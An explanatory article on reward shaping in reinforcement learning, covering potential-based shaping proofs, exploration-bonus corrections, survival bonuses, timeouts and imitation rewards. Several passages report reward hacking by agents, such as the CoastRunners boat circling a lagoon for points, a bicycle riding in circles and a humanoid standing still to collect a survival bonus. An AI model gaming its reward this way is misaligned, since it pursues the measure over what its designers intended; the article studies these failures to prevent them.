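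A bonus that totals zero can still help because the agent learns about the immediate bonus before it learns about the distant deduction. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn to treat places it reaches late in an episode as bad, although in an exploration task those are often the places it should visit. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction averages zero.

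They tested both versions on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. Since the count starts again with each episode, this bonus never fades. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it often made a detour optimal:

| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length afterwards |
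|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 steps |
| PBIM | Never | – |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 steps |

With a smaller bonus (α = 0.005) and γ = 0.99, all four agents learned the task. The agent with the ordinary bonus was the fastest, at 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for normalised PBIM. The agent with no bonus was the slowest but found the shortest routes. Forbes and colleagues think that in easier tasks the agent can learn about the deduction too early and start ignoring the bonus while it is still useful.

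On a grid with a cliff along one edge, a Q-learner with an RND bonus never reached the goal, while one with normalised PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. On a longer version of the grid, where agents needed some help with exploring, normalised PBIM led to a higher average return than no bonus, but none of the agents settled on a stable policy.

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because its episodes are long. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), neither version of PBIM scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99. Cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step can therefore require a deduction of 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹⁹. After deductions of this size, the agent learned to stand still. The researchers ran each version only once, but the failure is unsurprising given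 how large the deductions were.

A more general method, *generalized reward matching*, can take each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The best delay in this game was one step, but the agent still scored significantly worse than with plain RND. With PIES, the agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. These conversions keep the bonuses from changing which policy is optimal, but here they also removed much of the help the agent needed to learn.

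The 2025 paper's own method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a preference based on the game's points. The agent keeps separate estimates of future points and future bonuses. Suppose its current policy is worth 10 in points and 5 in bonuses, for a total of 15. An action worth 9 in points and 7 in bonuses totals 16, so the ordinary bonus would lead the agent to prefer it even though it loses points. ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 1, bringing the total just below 15. If another action is worth 11 in points but only 3 in bonuses, its total is 14, and ADOPS raises the bonus by 1 to bring the total up to 15.

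ADOPS therefore doesn't have to take back every bonus. Before the agent has found any points, an accurate estimate of future points is the same for every action, and the rule leaves the bonus for unusually novel actions unchanged. The proof that ADOPS keeps the optimal policy assumes the estimates are accurate, and early in training they are not. An error that makes an unexplored route look slightly worse than the current policy could cancel the bonus for taking it. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a variant, ADOPES, that starts with the ordinary RND bonus and phases in the corrections during training.

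Every version of ADOPS ended with a higher average score than plain RND, but the researchers report a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). They compared several variants, so one p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence that the corrections improve on the ordinary bonus. The evidence that ADOPS beats PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for every version.

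## The bicycle that rode in circles and the boat that never finished

PBIM and ADOPS build on a 1999 theorem that came from an attempt to explain why some shaping rewards taught the wrong behaviour. In one of the best-known cases, from 1998, an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

### A reward for half of every circle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe training a program first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The program learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the move it actually makes next instead of the best-rated one. The second task is hard because the program has to stay upright and steer for a particular place at the same time. A bicycle steered at random will fall over long before it reaches a distant goal. So the researchers rewarded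 the program for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalize it for riding away.

The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal, and lost nothing on the other half. The researchers concluded that the reward function had rewarded the circling. Klassen (2016) quotes their diagnosis in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem.

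Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row, forward or back, has a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth position into the goal has a reward of 100. To get the bicycle moving in the right direction, the designer adds 3 for each forward move between positions. If the bicycle goes two positions forward and two back, the four moves total −4 and the two forward moves add 6, so each lap has a net reward of 2, or 0.5 per move.

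Without discounting, riding laps forever has an infinite return, which no reward at the goal can match. With discounting, the formula c/(1 − γ) from the maze gives the approximate value of the laps. At γ = 0.99 they are worth about 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the optimal policy is to ride to the goal and collect the reward of 100. At γ = 0.999 they are worth about 500, so the optimal policy is to keep riding laps. The optimal policy changes at about γ = 0.995.

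A designer who tests this reward at γ = 0.99 will therefore find nothing wrong with it. If someone later moves the goal further away, it is sensible to raise the discount factor to match, because a reward 500 moves away keeps less than 1 percent of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 61 percent at γ = 0.999. But with the longer course and the higher discount factor, the bonus that worked on the short course makes laps optimal.

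Even then, the bicycle can do better than laps near the start. Each forward move earns a net 2, so it should first ride to the fourth position and then go back and forth there. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle stayed around its starting point. If their bonus worked like the one in this example, riding straight ahead would have earned more per second than circling, and the program had probably settled on a behaviour that was easy to learn and earned enough. A better learner might have ridden most of the way and circled the goal.

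Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in robot soccer. A player that was supposed to score goals got an extra reward for reaching the ball. It learned to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score. Parr also tells the bicycle story with a different bonus, for staying upright. That bonus can fail too, because turning towards the goal risks a fall, and the bicycle may earn more reward by circling safely.

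One alternative is to train on easier versions of the task first, as Skinner did with his dog. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) uses such a curriculum, and its agent follows assigned paths, including full circles, slaloms and lane changes, at up to 7 metres per second.

### Taking the reward back

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for moving away what it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the learner then receives the task's own reward plus

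F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. This holds for any Φ, even a bad one, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions. However, Φ must be 0 once an episode has ended, and an undiscounted task must eventually end whatever the learner does.

Adding up F over an episode shows why the rule works. If the episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum is

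[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with s₂ and every later state, so everything cancels except the two ends. After T moves the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is 0 if the episode has ended. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards 0, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics. The work a hiker does against gravity likewise depends on the heights of the start and end of the walk, not on the route between them.

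Giving the row of positions potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0, fixes the problem. (Klassen uses 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9, which is equivalent without discounting.) If γ = 1, each forward move between positions adds 3 to the reward and each backward move subtracts 3, so a lap's total reward is −4, the same as with no bonus.

With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards for moving forward and back no longer cancel exactly. The first forward move earns 0.99 × (−6) + 9 = 3.06, and the move back loses only 2.91. Each lap therefore gains a little shaping reward, as in the earlier mistake, but riding laps has no overall advantage in shaping reward over riding to the goal. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal collects 3.06 + 0.99 × 3.03 + 0.9801 × 3 = 9 in discounted shaping rewards, and one that rides laps forever also collects exactly 9. The table gives the total returns from the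 first position.

| Reward | γ | Ride to the goal | Ride laps forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move costs and goal only | 0.99 | 94.1 | −100 |
| With 3 extra per forward move | 0.99 | 103.0 | 51.5 |
| With the potential | 0.99 | 103.1 | −91 |
| Move costs and goal only | 0.999 | 96.7 | −1,000 |
| With 3 extra per forward move | 0.999 | 105.7 | 501.5 |
| With the potential | 0.999 | 105.7 | −991 |

The comparison also shows that the part of the original bonus that ignores direction caused the problem. A bonus of 3 for a forward move and 0 for a backward one is the same as 1.5 for every move, plus another 1.5 for going forward and minus 1.5 for going back. The part that depends on direction is potential-based (at γ = 1) and harmless. The flat 1.5 turns a penalty of 1 per move into a net reward of 0.5, so the bicycle gains reward by staying on the road.

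A similar change fixes the soccer player's reward. If the designer assigns a potential of 1 to having the ball and 0 to not having it, gaining the ball adds about 1 to the reward and losing it subtracts 1. Vibrating against the ball then no longer increases the player's total reward.

Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the γ in the formula, which can bring the problem back. Suppose the maze robot stands beside the exit on a square with a potential of 10, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for getting out. With the correct formula, the robot loses 0.1 for each step it stands still, or a discounted total of 10 if it never leaves. Getting out earns 1 and gives up the potential of 10, for a total of −9, so leaving is better by 1, as it is in the original task. Without the γ, the robot loses nothing by standing still, so it does better to stay.

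### The proof with Q-values

The cancelling sum compares whole episodes. The proof that Klassen presents works one move at a time, and it gives a stronger result. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, by which the value of a move is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next move:

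Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that the move might lead to, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The last Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. Now write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, and F for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s):

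Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaped reward r + F. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same.

Klassen adds that the same shift holds for any policy, including poor ones. A policy that is 2 points worse than the best from some state is still 2 points worse under the shaped reward. In practice, training usually stops at a good but imperfect policy, so a guarantee that covered only perfect policies would be of little use.

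It also limits what potential-based shaping can do. Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so no advantage changes. A learner that follows the exact policy gradient therefore behaves the same with any potential. In the corridor with a penalty for every step, the exact gradient pushes the policy towards stopping in the first cell, and no potential function can reverse this.

### The converse

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a potential-based reward is safe. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

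A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless, though people sometimes take this to mean otherwise. In the row of positions, the 3 extra per forward move isn't potential-based, yet at γ = 0.99 the best policy is still to ride to the goal. Parr states the claim more exactly, saying that a bonus without a potential changes the optimal policy in some task, which may not be the task at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in each given task, and potential-based shaping is only one part of that set.

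How much the converse matters therefore depends on how much the designer knows. Jenner and colleagues point out that the 1999 version assumes no knowledge of where actions lead, so it allows for tasks in which a robot can jump from any square to any other. The designer of a maze robot knows that it can't do this, so perhaps some other bonus is safe in every maze without teleportation.

Jenner and colleagues closed most of this gap. They assume that the designer knows which moves are impossible but is unsure about the rest, such as where the walls are or how often the wheels slip. They also assume that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Under these conditions, potential-based rewards are still the only additions that are safe in every task the designer might face. To use other additions safely, the designer needs to know more about the particular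 task.

Their paper also leads to a way to check an existing bonus. A robot on a grid can reach the diagonally adjacent square by going east and then north, or north and then east. If the bonus is potential-based, the robot earns the same total discounted bonus on both routes. A bonus of 1 for moving east, given only on the bottom row, fails this test, because a robot starting on that row earns 1 if it goes east first and nothing if it goes north first. Jenner and colleagues prove that, with γ below 1, a bonus that passes for every pair of two-move routes with the same start and end must be potential-based, as long as any two moves from the same state can each be followed by a move that leads to a shared state. This is always possible on an open grid, since the robot can go back to where it started.

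Researchers have since extended the theorem from fixed potentials to ones that change over time or depend on the action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the extra reward may change as the program learns. It concludes that the relationship between the speed of this change and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

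### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful. The best choice would be V*(s), the return from state s under the optimal policy. Every shaped state value is then 0. In the row of positions with γ = 1, V* is 97, 98, 99 and 100. A forward move from the first position earns a shaped reward of −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and the move back earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The learner can tell which move is better from the immediate reward alone, without waiting for value to spread back from the goal.

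A designer who knew V* would not need the learner, so Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates of it. Their first test used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction.

From most squares the random moves cancel out on average, so an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress. The number of steps still needed is roughly the distance, measured along the rows and columns, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues used the negative of this number as the potential. Moving one square closer gives a shaped reward of −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and moving one square away gives −2.25. An attempt to move towards the goal gives an average shaped reward of 0, as it should if the estimate is right. They also tried a potential half as large to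 see how a cruder guess would perform.

In the second test, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected. With n flags collected and t the estimated number of steps for going directly to the goal, it was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The fraction estimates how much of the task remains, assuming that the goal counts as a fifth stage and that the agent is halfway through the current one. Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5, and walking between flags earns nothing extra. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, because the state records which ones it has. A finer estimate served as a second potential for comparison.

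According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials based on distances and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. The tests were favourable, though, because on an open grid the distance to the goal is an excellent guide to the number of steps left. In a maze, a dead end beside the exit would have nearly the highest potential, and the robot might spend a long time there before learning to avoid it.

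### The same thing as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learners that store their Q-values in a table. One receives the shaping reward F at every move, while the other never receives it but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for each state s. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates at every step.

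A single move in the repaired row illustrates this. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the bicycle moves from the second position, which has a potential of −6, to the third, which has a potential of −3. The learner with shaping starts with estimates of 0 and receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its estimate for going forward rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The other learner starts with estimates of −6 and −3 in the two positions and receives −1, so its estimate for going forward rises by 0.5 × (−1 − 3 + 6) = 1, from −6 to −5. For both learners, the estimate for going forward is now 1 higher than the estimate for going back.

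Wiewiora proved by induction that, after any number of moves, each of the second learner's estimates is still higher than the first learner's by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state. Most rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between estimates. Examples are picking the best-rated move, doing so with occasional random moves, and the softmax rule, which gives better-rated moves higher probabilities. Under these rules, the two learners therefore behave alike. The result extends to Sarsa, including Sarsa(λ), the version that trained the bicycle.

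For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is another way of setting the initial value estimates. Sutton and Barto advise putting hints into those estimates directly, and Wiewiora recommends this as the simpler method. The shaping reward encodes the designer's beliefs about each state, which experience gradually replaces, but it adds no new information about the task.

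A first guess can still greatly speed up exploration. In the earlier corridor of 20 cells, with a bonus of 1 at the end and no penalty per step, we can give cell i a potential of i/20. When a Q-learner moves forward, its estimate for that move rises or, in the last cell, stays the same. When it stops, it loses the cell's potential, so its estimate for stopping falls. As with the penalty for stopping, the learner therefore reaches the bonus after at most 20 failures instead of about a million.

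A policy gradient learner that scores each episode by its total return gets no such help. If it stops in the fifth cell, it has collected 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 on the way and loses 0.25 by stopping, for a total of −0.05. If it stops in the first cell, its total is also −0.05. Every failed episode has the same return, so the learner still learns nothing from a batch of failures. A policy gradient learner that scores single moves with a learned estimate of V can benefit, but only until its estimates account for the potential.

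The Q-learner's success also depends on having the right potential. Suppose the designer gets the sign wrong and gives cell i a potential of −i/20. The estimate for stopping now rises whenever the learner stops, and the estimate for going forward falls. The learner soon stops in the first cell unless a random move takes it further. Going forward is still the optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the learner is less likely to find it than it was without shaping. Parr describes the damage from a terrible potential as limited, because the optimal policy doesn't change, but in a long corridor the learner may still fail to find that policy.

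Wiewiora warns of the same danger more generally. If the initial estimates are below the true values, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are above the true values and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, as it does for an optimistic learner on Deep Sea. A potential that is too high is therefore safer than one that is too low.

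The equivalence is less useful for a neural network, since a designer can't easily set a network's initial output for every state. Even if they could, training on one state would shift the estimates for many others. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might still be worthwhile when there are too many states for a table, because the designer can use any function of the state as the potential, including one that the learner's estimates can't represent.

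### The boat in the lagoon

The most famous reward loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, and they assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

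The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as the targets reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, and it never finished the race. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

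The boat's circles look just like the bicycle's, and Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind explain them in the same way. They say the targets were a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, as shaping rewards can when they aren't potential-based. OpenAI instead says that the targets were how the game kept score, and that the game did not directly reward progress around the course.

Which description is right matters because the theorem's guarantee applies to the optimal policy for the task's *own* reward. Suppose first that the agent had a reward for finishing and that someone had added the targets to guide it there. The designer could then use the theorem to fix the problem by treating the targets like the flags on the grid, with a potential that depends on how many different targets the boat has hit so far. Hitting a target that has reappeared would leave the potential unchanged and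 earn nothing extra, and finishing would again be the best policy.

If the score was the whole reward, staying in the lagoon was a better way to earn points than racing, and a potential-based bonus would not have changed that. Suppose a boat gets 100 points for completing the course and 120 for staying in the lagoon. Without discounting, a potential based on distance along the track adds the same amount to both totals, so the lagoon still earns 20 points more. The bonus might lead the agent to try racing first, but a good enough learner would eventually discover the lagoon.

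OpenAI's version is more convincing, since it comes from the people who ran the experiment and explains where the points came from. Krakovna and colleagues have a point about the purpose of the targets, which the game's makers presumably placed to draw players along the route. The targets can encourage a human player, who also wants to win the race, but the agent had only the score. To make finishing optimal, the designers would first have had to change the task's reward, for example to −1 per second until the boat crosses the line. A potential based on distance along the track could then have helped the agent learn.

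OpenAI's suggestions go beyond adjusting the bonus. An agent that learned by imitating people would try to finish the course, because nearly all people do. Human judges could rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thinks a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Each method adds information about what people want from a boat race, which the score didn't contain. But these methods can also fail. For example, an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious, even where the stakes are much higher.

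## When the end of an episode is itself a reward

When an episode ends, its rewards stop. The agent therefore gains by ending an episode if the remaining rewards would have been negative, and loses if they would have been positive. The corridor learner that stopped in the first cell gained by avoiding the step penalties. A bonus for staying alive instead gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode.

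### A bonus for staying alive

Suppose a robot gets +1 for every step, the goal is worth 10 and lies 20 steps away, and the experimenter stops each episode after 100 steps. Walking straight to the goal earns 20 + 10 = 30, while loitering until the episode ends earns 100. Walking straight there would earn more only if the goal were worth more than 80. Discounting at γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, but loitering still earns more, 63 to 26. Without discounting, the best policy is to loiter for 80 steps and then walk to the goal, which earns 110. The robot can follow this policy only if it can tell how much time is left.

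Survival bonuses are common in training walking robots, whose episodes end when they fall. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a constant bonus at every step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. Rewards for walking usually include penalties for effort, so without a bonus, a robot that walks badly may get the most reward by falling immediately.

The size of the bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and tested the resulting policies without the bonus. The policies trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the others. The walker learned to fall forward if the bonus was too small and to stand still if it was too large.

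*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports the second problem in Humanoid, a standard simulated robot that gets a bonus of 5 per step for staying upright. Standing still for a whole episode of 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing, and the search found policies that did this. The researchers removed the bonus during training, and one version of their method still solved the task. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour and remedy. The two-legged walker, by contrast, hardly learned to walk without a bonus, so the right size of the bonus seems to depend on the robot and the learning method.

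A bonus the agent can collect only once doesn't build up this way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that such a bonus can still change which behaviour is best.

### The potential left over at the end

Potential-based shaping, which was meant to prevent such side effects, can still cause them in finite episodes unless the final potential is 0. It adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an episode of N moves, and the first term depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this term can change the optimal policy.

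Suppose a maze has two ways to end an episode. The exit gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. A dead end, where the robot falls into a pit, gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 5, perhaps because the designer measured distance to the exit through the walls. The robot starts on a square with a potential of 2 and passes a junction with a potential of 4. With γ = 1, the totals are:

| Route | Task reward | Total with the pit at 5 | Total with the pit at 0 |
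|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, then exit | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| Junction, then pit | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 |

With a potential of 5, the pit is better than the exit by 4. Setting the pit's potential to 0 makes the exit better by 1, as in the original task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because no shaping reward follows the last move to subtract the final state's potential, so any potential that state has stays in the total.

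Discounting does little to prevent this. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The worse ending has the higher shaped return for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

He had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead of the last potential. That doesn't work because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, so it can still gain by ending the episode from a state with a high potential. The 1999 theorem dealt with the shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, but he argues that the potentials of those states matter instead, because they are part of the shaping reward for moving into the goal.

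The error can also mislead several agents at once. In a game that Grześ analyses, the first of two agents chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Ending at −10 is never stable, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe branch. But if the designer gives the −10 outcome a large enough potential and stops the game there, neither agent can gain by leaving it.

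The final potential is usually set to zero, but other values can be safe. Bahrpeyma's more general requirement is that the term left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Without discounting, giving every ending the same potential meets this requirement. With γ below 1, a positive potential shared by all endings would favour ending sooner. Forbes and colleagues also allow the final and initial terms to depend on the agent's actions, as long as the dependence cancels. PBIM, which deducts exploration bonuses on the last step, uses a non-zero final potential of this kind.

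The zero rule can also make a survival bonus harmless. A bonus of c per step is the shaping reward for a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, because γΦ − Φ is then c. If the potential is 0 after the end, the reward for the last move must be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100 instead of 1. This final reward equals the discounted sum of the bonuses the agent would have collected from that move on if it had stayed alive forever, so its discounted bonuses total 100 whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 90.

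### Keeping the leftover potential

A drawback of the zero rule is that if the task gives a reward only at the goal, every failed episode from the same start has the same total return, as in the corridor with a potential of i/20 in cell i.

Suppose the learner keeps the potential of the cell where it stops. Stopping in the fifth cell then earns 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 and stopping in the first earns 0, so even a learner that only compares whole episodes can tell which attempt was better. However, stopping in the last cell earns 0.95, the same as finishing with a reward of 1 and a final potential of 0, so the learner has a reason to walk the corridor but gains nothing by taking the last step.

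In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues accept this change to the optimal policy and correct for it with a second learner. They first solve a coarse version of the task, such as one where the agent moves between rooms instead of squares. The value of each room becomes the potential of every square in it, and the agent keeps this potential when an episode ends.

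One learner trains on the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same actions but receives only the task's own reward, and it supplies the final policy. This second learner must use an *off-policy* method such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. It converges to the optimal policy if the first learner keeps trying every action. A standard policy gradient method can't be used for the second learner because it needs episodes generated by the policy it is training.

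In a grid of eight rooms, ordinary Q-learning didn't find a good route in a reasonable time, but the paired learners did. Cipollone and colleagues also tested the same potential with and without the zero rule, and the version without it learned noticeably faster. Early in training, only that version gave higher returns to failed episodes that ended nearer the goal. Adding impossible shortcuts to the coarse map slowed learning, but the agent still found the right policy.

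The leftover term is also useful in R-MAX, an algorithm designed to seek out unknown states. When R-MAX plans a route, it treats each unknown state as the end of the route. Grześ shows that if all unknown states have a potential of 0, even an excellent potential function has no effect on where R-MAX explores. Positive potentials can direct it to the more promising unknown states without breaking its guarantees, as long as the task's real terminal states, once known, have a potential of 0.

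### Tasks that end and attempts that time out

Experimenters usually limit the length of an episode, either because the task itself has a time limit or because a limit is convenient for training. A football match ends after 90 minutes, so a losing team should take more risks near the end. A walking robot in training stops after 1,000 steps only because the experimenter wants to restart it, so it should walk as if it were going to continue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed how harmful it is to confuse the two kinds of limit.

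The confusion affects the value estimates. After an ordinary move from s to s′, a learner adjusts its estimate for s towards r + γV(s′). After a move that ends the task, it uses r alone, because nothing follows. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step of steady walking and γ = 0.99, so walking forever is worth 100. If the program treats a timeout as the end of the task, the last step has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. That step looks like any other, so the learner averages the conflicting targets. With episodes of 300 steps, one target in 300 is wrong, and the estimate settles at about 75.

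The error grows as the robot improves, because a robot that soon falls over never reaches the time limit. This matches what Pardo and colleagues saw on several simulated robots, where standard PPO kept up with a corrected version at first and then stopped improving.

If the limit is part of the task, the correction is to give the learner the remaining time as an input. If the limit only interrupts an attempt, the learner should keep using r + γV(s′) at the timeout, which the researchers call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They compared both corrections on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move had a penalty of 1, standing still was free, and episodes lasted at most three steps:

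- The standard Q-learner always headed for the nearer goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there.
- The learner that knew the remaining time went to the nearer goal if it could reach it and otherwise stood still.
- The learner with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50, which is best if the agent has unlimited time.

Both of the last two are correct, since they solve different tasks. The difference is clearest on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With 300-step episodes and the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without that input and with γ = 1, PPO learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright.

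With partial-episode bootstrapping, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. The agent trained for 50 steps at a time, usually enough for one target, and Pardo and colleagues then tested it for 1,000 steps. It reached far more targets with partial-episode bootstrapping than without it.

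Timeouts also interfere with learning from stored experience. How often an agent runs out of time depends on its policy, so old experience reflects a timeout rate that no longer applies. On one grid, a Q-learner did much worse as its memory grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learned faster and memory size made almost no difference.

The correction relies on the learner's estimate at the timeout, so it can't help if that estimate is uninformed. An agent that always starts in the same place and has too little time to reach the goal still learns nothing about it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

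Treating the limit as an interruption also doesn't fix a bad reward. In the survival-bonus example with γ = 0.99, it raises the value of loitering from 63 to 100.

The same distinction between timeouts and true endings applies to potentials. Grześ's rule sets the potential to 0 in both cases, which is correct at a timeout if the learner assigns no value to what follows. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the learner adds its value estimate for the last state, which shaping has already lowered by Φ(s_N). The potential left over when the shaping rewards are summed cancels this reduction, so the designer should keep the normal potential at a timeout. Setting it to 0 would leave the reduction uncancelled.

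Many programs now routinely separate endings from timeouts. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this standard practice for off-policy methods. According to *rl-triton* (2026), a software library, the record stored after a timeout belongs to the next episode, so a program must not use its value as the value of continuing the episode that timed out.

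*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, about 460 extra steps reduce the discounted sum of the missing rewards to less than 1. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) addresses the same bias in evaluating policies for robot arms. Counting every timed-out attempt as a failure makes a policy look worse than it is, because some of those attempts would have succeeded with more time.

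### Rewards learned from demonstrations

A reward can favour long or short episodes even without an explicit survival bonus or step penalty. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this in *adversarial imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a hand-designed reward. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. It gives each move a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the move looks like the expert's. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to imitate the expert.

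There are several ways to turn D into a reward. These are three common ones, with natural logarithms:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank moves in the same order, but the first always gives a positive reward and the second always gives a negative one. Implementations usually give a reward of 0 after an episode ends. With the first formula, any further move therefore earns more than ending the episode, however unlike the expert's it is, while with the second, even a perfect imitation earns less.

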